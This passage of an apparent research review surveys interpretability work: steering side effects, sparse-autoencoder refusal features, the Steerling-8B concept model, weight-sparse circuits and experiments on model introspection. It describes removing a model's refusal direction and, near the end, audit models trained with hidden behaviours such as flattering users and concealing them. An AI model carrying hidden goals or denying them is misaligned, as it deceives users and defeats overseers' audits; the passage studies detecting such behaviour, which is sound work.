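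Choosing what else to test is difficult. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread, and the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of them. The researchers could still forecast which side effects were most likely, which would help a tester decide where to look but wouldn't rule out the rest. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to manipulate but also worse at several ability tests, even on safe inputs.

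### A refusal feature that did not transfer

A finding about a model's internals may also fail on a different kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat data but that failed to generalise to web text. The original experiment, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, shows a slightly different problem. They trained two sparse autoencoders of the same design on the same small chat model, one with web text and the other with the same amount of conversation data.

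The researchers already knew a direction in the model's activity that controls refusal, so they could check whether each autoencoder captured it. The autoencoder trained on conversations had a clear refusal feature, and removing that feature was slightly more effective than removing the known direction at stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. The autoencoder trained on web text had no comparable feature. It needed more than 32 features to match the refusal direction as closely as the other did with one. The learned features failed to transfer, even though the refusal direction was in the model all along.

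A standard coverage score barely reflected the failure. On conversations, the two autoencoders avoided 96% and 95% of the damage from ablation, so an autoencoder can score high and still lack the one feature a safety auditor needs. Training on relevant data solved the problem here, but an auditor would have to know in advance which data is relevant. The experiment used only one 0.5-billion-parameter model and one autoencoder per dataset.

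Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found good features within single domains but uneven transfer between datasets. Linear probes were also inconsistent, so the clinical probe might do worse on messages from another health service. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, reports that features learned only from text also responded to images. The paper describes this result as preliminary and warns against reading too much into it.

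### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that methods based on a model's internals should be compared with simpler ones, such as prompting and fine-tuning. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which the simpler methods often steered models better.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The goal was to make answers express a chosen concept without harming the model in other ways. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

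The table shows some results for the smaller model. Another AI model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for expressing the concept and one for staying relevant to the user's request. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. A-PSR is a steering method that learns how strongly to act on each token.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
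|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Full fine-tuning is harder to compare because Yang and colleagues tested it on only 13 concepts here, against 50 for the others. The method in the last row is the most relevant to the clinical study, which built its separator vector in much the same way, by subtracting one average from another. That method was among the weaker ones, so better steering might have corrected more of Qwen's errors. In other languages, it expressed the concept about as strongly as in English but damaged relevance more than twice as much.

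Steering with sparse autoencoder features has improved since AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to topic tags on question-and-answer forum posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. Their features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

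Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right. If steering with a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that supports the label in a way that reading example texts can't. Such tests still need a comparison with random features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work in which random features did about as well as trained ones on several standard measures, including tests that edit a model's activity.

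## Steerling, a language model built from named concepts

Circuit tracing, probes and feature steering all start with a finished model. Developers can instead design a model so that its outputs pass through identifiable parts. Guide Labs, a company, tried this with Steerling-8B, released in February 2026. It describes the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), Steerling-8B is the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

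Madsen, Ismail and colleagues developed Steerling and ran these evaluations themselves. They explain the design and report the results in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). There are few outside tests of the model.

### A sum with a remainder

Steerling has 8 billion parameters, most of them in a 32-layer transformer. In training, the developers hid random tokens and the model learned to fill them in. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order, while most language models write from left to right.

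Between the last layer and the logits, a concept module splits the final state into three parts:

final state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 known concepts, which the developers named before training. Its 101,196 unknown concepts start without names, and the model learns what to use them for during training. Each concept has a direction in the model's activity. The module estimates how active each concept is, from 0 to 1, multiplies its direction by that number and adds up the results. It uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token.

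The step from final state to logits is linear, so every logit splits in the same way. Suppose a concept named "US state capitals" adds 5 to the logit for "Austin" at full activity. At an activity of 0.8, it adds 4.

The sum is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. It would be exact even with random concepts. Error nodes similarly make Anthropic's graphs match the original model. The developers therefore had to train the model to rely on its concepts, partly by blanking out some of the remainder at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

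In the equation, a prediction can draw on unnamed concepts and the remainder as well as named concepts. This contradicts the claim in Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

The split also covers only the last step, so it might attribute "Austin" to "US state capitals" without showing whether the transformer identified Texas first. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

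### Where the names come from

The developers built their list of concepts with a system called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, typically about 150 tokens long, and used the language model Mistral Small 3.1 to tag each passage. In a web page about Pokémon, for example, one passage was tagged for game mechanics and another for anime and storytelling. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, used Mistral to name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list also includes short sets of concepts for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content.

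A smaller model then labelled the training corpus. Mistral rated the smaller model's labels on passages held out from that model's training, and gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present.

The developers also tested the names with human annotators. Nine annotators saw the words most typical of 100 concepts, without the names, and recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses. For 34 of these concepts, eight annotators then rated competing names without knowing who had written them. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. This is good evidence that the names fit the texts, but it doesn't show that the matching parts of Steerling respond to the same thing.

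Steerling learned its known concepts from the passage labels. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not which words express it, so training combines the model's estimates for the hidden tokens:

probability in passage = 1 − product of (1 − probability at each token)

Three tokens that each have a 50% probability of expressing a concept give a combined probability of 87.5%. In principle, the model can satisfy a label by activating the concept on a word barely related to that concept.

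During training, the unknown concepts learn to reproduce what remains of the final state after the labelled concepts are subtracted. A penalty reduces how much they repeat information already in the known concepts.

### One output traced three ways

Madsen and colleagues demonstrate three kinds of attribution on one passage of generated text. For input attribution, they use integrated gradients, moving each prompt token from the mask marker to its actual value, and shade the words with the highest scores. The mask is a better stand-in for a missing word than a row of zeros, because masked words appeared throughout Steerling's training.

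Concept attribution adds up each concept's contributions to the tokens in the passage and ranks the totals. It is the only one of the three that gives an exact sum.

To trace a passage to training data, Steerling's developers average the model's internal state over the passage, convert it to the format of a search index and retrieve the most similar of about 11 billion training passages. Users can follow the results to the source documents. When the developers searched for passages already in the index, the right one was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't show that the retrieved passages influenced the output.

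Madsen and colleagues say that they measure similarity, not causation. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) promises to trace a harmful output to the training documents that "shaped it", but a similarity search can't establish that a document shaped an output.

### How much the concepts carry

To measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts, the developers compare the sizes of the three parts of the logit, ignoring their signs:

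concept share = (|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

The table shows the average share after each stage of training, with two other measures of the concept module. Overlap measures how much information the known and unknown concepts have in common, so lower is better. Label match is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words promoted by a concept fit the concept's name.

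| Training stage | Concept share | Overlap | Label match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 0.851 | 1.907 | 3.73 |
| Extra training, including maths and code | 0.876 | 1.546 | 3.77 |
| Instruction training | 0.893 | 2.863 | 3.81 |

The final share of 89% includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't tell us how much the named ones carry.

Ignoring the signs can also make the remainder look unimportant. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The concept share is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, even though the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2. A concept that adds 5 to every token's logit also raises the share, but it doesn't affect the prediction, because only differences between logits matter. Measuring contributions to the margin between two candidate tokens, as other attribution methods do, would avoid this second problem.

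Design choices also affect the share. In trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the remainder raised the share to 1 by construction but made the model worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. In another trial, using a full-size table of unknown concepts instead of a compressed one raised the share from about 0.80 to 0.90 without making anything easier for a person to read.

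### Correct sums with wrong labels

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would be correct, and changing it would have the predicted effect, but its name would be incomplete. Someone auditing a hiring model for gender bias could see "sports" in the ranking and miss the influence of gender.

This is called concept leakage. It can happen because the model is trained to predict words and will use anything that helps it do so, including a named concept. To limit leakage, the developers at first fed the correct labels into the last step instead of the model's own estimates, then gradually stopped doing this.

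A concept's name can also be accurate but too broad to be useful. If a false statement about one training technique is traced to "machine learning", the auditor learns almost nothing about the mistake.

The label-match score of 3.81 is only partly reassuring. On Mistral's scale, 3 means the promoted words partly represent the concept, with significant off-topic items, and 4 means they mostly do. The score measures which words a concept promotes but not when the concept becomes active, so it could easily miss the gender information in "sports". Mistral also wrote the tags and the names, so its judgement isn't independent of them. Humans rated the text labels about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which suggests Mistral isn't lenient, but that check didn't cover the directions inside Steerling.

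The rise in overlap after instruction training is another reason to be cautious about the ranking. If unnamed concepts hold some of the same information as a named one, the ranking will understate how much that information matters.

### Steering with the model's own concepts

Adding a concept's direction to the model's activity should make the model write about that concept. The developers tried this on 72 random concepts, and Mistral scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

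| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After extra training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. Less common concepts did badly, and roughly a third never became active at any strength, so having an exact place in the sum did not make a concept a reliable control. Madsen and colleagues attribute these problems to the model never having been steered this way in training.

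The developers then added short phases that trained the model to activate an injected concept and use words typical of it. In a trial run, extra training without these phases raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21, and adding them raised it only to 1.24. They improved quality more, from 0.99 to 1.14. But the final model's combined score only matched what prompting had achieved before the extra training.

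To suppress a concept, Steerling's developers push the model's activity away from it and also lower the logits of related words. Lowering those logits can keep a topic out of the text even if the concept was not causing the model to write about it, so successful suppression is only weak evidence that the concept was the cause. In the clinical triage test, overriding Steerling's most relevant concepts corrected its decisions no better than overriding random ones.

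### The cost in performance

The developers compared Steerling with older open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The table's columns show average scores on two different sets of benchmarks, so they aren't comparable.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
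| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. The models also differ in data, computing power and training methods, so neither gap measures the effect of interpretability alone.

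Madsen and colleagues' better evidence comes from training smaller models with and without a concept module. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. But the largest training budget in these experiments was about 1/250 of Steerling's. The module also made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling, and the developers acknowledge that this makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would measure the module's effect directly.

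They also report that interpretability improves with scale, since all four of their measures improved as they used more computing power. The forecasts for Steerling itself were less consistent. Its concept share after the extra training was 0.876, below the forecast of 0.915. Its overlap, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 forecast from computing power alone, but much worse than the 0.62 from a second forecast, which treated model size and data separately and fitted the small models better.

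### Tests from outside the company

In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues examined Steerling-8B independently, though the model's developers thank Barbiero for feedback on their own paper. Barbiero and colleagues measured how the model's final state responds to small changes in the input, and how much of that response the most active named concepts could account for. About 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the named ones, accounted for nearly all of it.

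Barbiero and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictions depend on named concepts. However, Steerling calculates every concept's activity from the same final state, so a large enough set of concepts might track most changes in that state whatever their names mean. Repeating the test with 500 random directions would show how much the named concepts add. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect, but keeping only 16 made the model's predictions worse.

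The researchers also trained small models on simple stories, using 623 concepts and four designs. Without a remainder, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a remainder closed most of this gap. Changing a concept had the weakest average effect on the next token in the design modelled on Steerling. Yet suppressing or injecting a whole group of concepts in that design changed the probability of related words more sharply than in any other. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers injected concepts into early layers of the Steerling-like model but changed them directly in the others.

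These mixed results are relevant to a concern raised in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts clearly affect which words the model uses, but nobody has shown that they govern what it decides, and the triage results suggest that they may not.

### OpenAI's models with few connections

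OpenAI restricted a model's connections rather than its concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model down to the parts needed for a simple task, such as closing a string of text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as "simpler, more traceable steps".

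Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard, even though they are made of single neurons and attention channels, units much finer than attention heads. The circuits also apply to a whole task, while Anthropic's graphs explain one answer at a time. In a comment on leogao's forum summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale from two neurons and two attention channels to something like a model's high-level goals.

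Weight-sparse models cost much more than Steerling. The forum version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes them as "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and says it is unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. Making the weights sparser also reduced the models' capability. To get around these problems, Gao and colleagues link a sparse model to an existing ordinary model and use the sparse one as a readable substitute, though their results are preliminary.

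A small circuit can still be the wrong explanation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data, not just on one task.

Barbiero and colleagues note that sparse weights constrain how a model computes but not what its parts mean. In Steerling, by contrast, many parts have names, but the 32 layers that activate them are unexplained.

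### The named share as a score

A share based only on named concepts would be less misleading than the published score, and calculating it from margins would remove contributions that don't affect the choice of word. But it would still depend on which concepts were on the list. A developer could raise the score by adding a concept as vague as "written English" that accounted for much of every prediction. An assessor would need to fix the list in advance and test the labels' accuracy on text the developer hadn't chosen. If named concepts accounted for 60% of a prediction but only three quarters of that came from accurately labelled concepts, the defensible score would be 45%.

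Comparing Steerling with an ordinary model would be harder, because an ordinary model has no concept module. An assessor could train one afterwards, but the score would then depend partly on how well that training went, as it does with Anthropic's transcoders.

Madsen and colleagues' own definition of an interpretable model suggests a more demanding test, in which an attribution must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Assessors could show people only the concept names and contributions, ask them how the output will change when the prompt does, and count how often they are right. Vague names would lower the score, as would a list of concepts too long to take in.

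## Experiments that ask models about their own workings

Every method so far has people or software examine a model from the outside. Asking the model to explain itself would take far less work, but a true self-report is hard to distinguish from a well-informed guess. A model's training text contains many descriptions of language models and of people describing their thoughts, so the model can give a plausible answer from general knowledge. It can also base its answer on its own earlier text.

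Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements for a self-report to count as introspective awareness.

| Requirement | A report that fails it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding: a different internal state would have produced a different report | A model calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to |
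| Internality: the effect doesn't pass through the model's own text | A model writes several odd sentences about the sea, then reports an obsession with the sea |
| Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state before reporting it | Researchers stimulate "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with the most strongly activated word |

To test for grounding, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model without relying on its answers. Lindsey did this by inserting something into the model's internal state and then asking the model about it.

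### Anthropic's concept-injection experiment

Lindsey first published the experiment in October 2025. It covered nine Claude models and used 50 randomly chosen words. For each word, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words:

concept vector = activity for this word − average activity for other words

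Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer injects the concept, as in ordinary steering. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before writing the concept word, and named the right concept. The requirement to report the thought first excluded answers in which the model could have worked out the concept from its own text.

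Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The model therefore usually failed, even under the best conditions. In one answer, with "ocean" injected, it denied having any injected thought and then described a calm ocean. Stronger injections often made its answers incoherent. The model may also have invented details in its successful answers, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive, because the experiment can verify only whether it detected an injection and identified the concept.

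Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. The injections might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, but they didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed a detection because that gave it an excuse to mention the injected word. When told it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of trials.

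The explanation in the prompt affected the results, though. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Another experiment tested whether models use their internal states even when they aren't asked to introspect. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier activity, which satisfies the grounding requirement, even though the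 report was false.

### A smaller model's bias towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tried a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected a concept while the model processed a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Detection accuracy seemed to reach 97.3% with the strongest injections at the first layer.

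They then injected the same concepts before questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 on these questions and 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. The two effects were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, with a correlation of 0.999, so a general bias towards "yes" explained all the apparent detection. Without an injection, the model favoured "no" by 3.96, so a rise of 3.19 still left "no" ahead on average. The accuracy figure corrected for this preference for "no", so a shift in the logits looked like a successful report.

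Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks that a model couldn't solve just by tending to answer "yes". When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model could do both tasks only when the concept was injected in early layers, and its accuracy fell to chance for later ones. Lindsey's best results came from much later layers, so the replication supports the claim that the model can detect internal changes, but not necessarily that it has the ability seen in Claude.

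Locating an altered sentence may not require much self-knowledge either. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran the task with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe that read its activity at the last token of the prompt. Early in training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, before any chat training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

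The probe had an advantage over the model because it learned from labelled trials, while the model received no examples. Even in an untrained model with random weights, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. The network's design alone carries a trace of the change to later tokens, so a model could learn to report that trace without any broader access to its own computation. Injecting at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the finished model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

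### How Gemma 3 detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used transcoder features to trace the detection process, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and looked for features that influenced whether the model answered "yes" or "no".

They found "gate" features in later layers that push the answer towards "no" by default. Features they call "evidence carriers", which are most common just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates. When the gates are suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

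To test this account, Macar and colleagues set the most important gates to the activity they have when nothing is injected, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into normal runs produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. No small group of evidence carriers was essential, because hundreds of thousands of them each contribute a little.

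The results also count against a simple bias towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction in the model's activity, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and separately injected the difference between their vectors and the opposite of that difference. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs.

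Naming the concept relies on mostly separate processes in later layers. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the model could often name the concept correctly even with the gates reset. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar separation in other open models, which could detect an injection without reliably identifying its content. The models' wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". One of Lindsey's Claude variants also favoured "apple" when it falsely claimed to detect a thought.

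A model might detect something unusual without identifying the disturbance as internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by manipulating the input instead of the model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B labelled these cases as internal changes too. When Llama had a separate option for a change to the input, its answers were close to chance. A model can therefore answer the original yes-or-no question correctly through a general sensitivity to irregularities.

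### How training and prompts change the answer

Gemma's base model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected one. Lindsey's tests also found no ability in base Claude models to distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one. In a related OLMo model, Macar and colleagues found that false alarms fell to around zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. These results are compatible with the success of OLMo's base model at locating altered sentences, because in that task the model was told that there was something to find.

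Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that controls refusal, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate test, adding one trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms.

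In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then asked the model whether it had detected them. Its most likely answer remained "no", although signs of detection appeared in its middle layers and faded near the final layers. Better prompts raised accuracy to as much as 84%. A self-report score would therefore depend heavily on how an assessor asked the question and how hard they tried to draw out an answer.

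### Five questions about a hidden change

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, built a test that separates several abilities. The software takes a question from an existing benchmark, alters one part of the model's computation (a point in the residual stream, an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature) and asks the model about the change. Because the researcher makes the change, they can check the model's report against a known answer.

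| Ability | What the model has to report | How Ferrara scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether its computation changed | How well the reports separate altered runs from unaltered ones |
| Confidence | How sure it is | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy and predicts which reports are right |
| Localization | Where the change happened | Accuracy compared with chance |
| Characterization | What kind of thing changed | Accuracy over a fixed list of categories, including a version that gives rare categories equal weight |
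| Reconstruction | What the change removed | Exact match, category match and similarity of meaning, with human checks |

Researchers compare these reports with three controls. In a sham run, the researcher changes nothing but asks the same questions, so a model that always reports a change gets no credit. In the second control, the researcher changes the activity in a random direction, ideally with the same effect on the output as the real alteration, to test whether the model can recognise the particular change or only a general disturbance. In the third, an unaltered copy of the model answers the questions after seeing only the visible text. If it does as well as the altered model, the altered model's report needn't come from private access to its computation.

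To score detection, Ferrara uses AUROC and a measure from psychology called d′:

d′ = z(share of altered runs reported as changed) − z(share of sham runs reported as changed)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model reports a change in 80% of altered runs and 20% of sham runs, d′ is about 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. If it reports a change in 80% of both, d′ is zero. This matters because models can strongly favour one answer whether or not a run was altered. In one set of tests, Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 89% of sham runs.

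### Reports at chance, probes well above it

Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found that none could usefully detect alterations to their runs. The largest set of tests used 11,216 matched pairs of altered and sham runs on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. AUROC was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. An equivalence test, which estimates how large an effect could have gone undetected, put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

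That bound is less firm than it looks, because it depends on how answers that didn't follow the required format are scored. Leaving them out gives a d′ of 0.004, while counting them as reports of no change gives −0.122. Neither figure suggests that the models can detect the alterations, but the scoring rule affects the estimate far more than the remaining statistical uncertainty does. The evidence is also thin for five of the eight models, which contributed only 10 to 88 usable pairs each.

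Ferrara ran two checks to find out why detection failed. A linear probe at the altered layer distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. At the later layers tested, probes made no errors on 48 held-out examples. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report one type of alteration. On directions not used in its training, this copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the test could detect a model that reported alterations. As in the clinical triage study, the probes found information that was available in the model but not reflected in its answers.

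Qwen's stated confidence weakly distinguished altered runs from sham runs. In every scorable trial, the model answered that nothing had changed, but its confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. Confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the best result among eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for the eight comparisons.

The other questions produced less evidence. On localization, the models declined to name a layer in 967 of 1,184 trials and offered a numerical guess in only 88. The characterization results didn't change the overall finding. Ferrara didn't score reconstruction, because an alteration such as blanking out some activity doesn't remove a concept with a known name. Scoring it would require altering features whose meanings researchers had already established.

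These results don't refute the Claude experiment, because Ferrara's models were small and many of the alterations blanked out or weakened activity, whereas Lindsey added a recognisable concept. Ferrara nevertheless argues that developers should check any oversight method based on self-reports, including written reasoning, against a model's internals. The experiments didn't test written reasoning directly.

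### Why Ferrara reports a profile

Ferrara reports the five abilities separately because nothing in the data shows how much each should count toward a combined score. A model that scores 0.9 for detection and 0.5 for localization has the same average, 0.7, as one that scores 0.5 and 0.9, but only the first would be useful as an alarm. Ferrara also reports whether each ability's score beats each control.

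Introspect-Bench, from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), tests models' behaviour without making hidden alterations to them, which brings it closer to ordinary use. Ferrara places the paper among studies that ask whether models can predict their own behaviour better than observers with the same data. If a model correctly predicted 70% of its own choices and an observer predicted 60%, knowledge they shared couldn't easily explain the difference. But this kind of test has no known internal event to check the model's report against, so it can't show which part of the computation the model has access to. A model could do well on Introspect-Bench and fail every question in Ferrara's battery, or do well on the battery and fail Introspect-Bench.

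### Do decisions and reports use the same components?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used component attribution to check self-reports. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might choose between washing machines according to five attributes, such as noise and price:

value of an option = sum of (character's weight for an attribute × scaled value of that attribute)

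The researchers chose the weights at random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. It learned them only from examples of the character's choices. The researchers then asked it to state the weights in separate conversations, so it couldn't work them out from its earlier answers. They never trained it to make these reports.

Atkinson and colleagues then estimated the weights implied by the model's choices and compared them with the reported weights. They call the correlation between the two "faithfulness", but the table uses "report accuracy" to avoid confusion with the faithfulness of a circuit.

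| Training step | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to make the right choices well before it could describe them. To find out what had changed, the researchers trained small add-ons for new characters on top of each version of the model. They kept 32 matched pairs in which both add-ons made good choices but only the one on the later version gave accurate reports.

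For each add-on, the researchers used attribution patching with integrated gradients to score how much each component contributed to making choices and to reporting the weights. They compared the two sets of scores with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, the components that mattered most for both tasks were concentrated at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, the most important components for reporting were also at layer 38, but those for making choices were at layer 49.

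The researchers also tested the scores by switching on only the parts of an add-on that mattered most for one task, then measuring the effect on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices had a common source inside the model. The test doesn't require anyone to understand the report itself.

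The similarity score can distinguish the two groups, but it can't reliably place an individual model in one of them. Scores varied widely among accurate reporters (standard deviation 0.26), so a score of 0.15 could easily belong to either group. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be guessing correctly in some other way. Every accurate reporter was built on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so some of the difference in scores could come from the extra training. A stronger test would compare accurate and inaccurate reporters built on the same version.

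### Training a model to report its behaviour

Auditors may care more about whether a self-report reveals a dangerous behaviour than about how the report arises. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe behaviours they had learned. They first made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned each to have a known behaviour. One copy added mistakes when asked to correct spelling, and another played down fire risks.

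The researchers then trained a single add-on, the introspection adapter, across many of these copies. The adapter learned to make each copy describe its implanted behaviour when asked about any unusual behaviour. It is a small set of LoRA weights, so an auditor can attach it to another model fine-tuned from the same original. Further training with DPO taught the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

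The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or favouring a country's interests. Their developers had trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examined the model's internals. An auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was correct.

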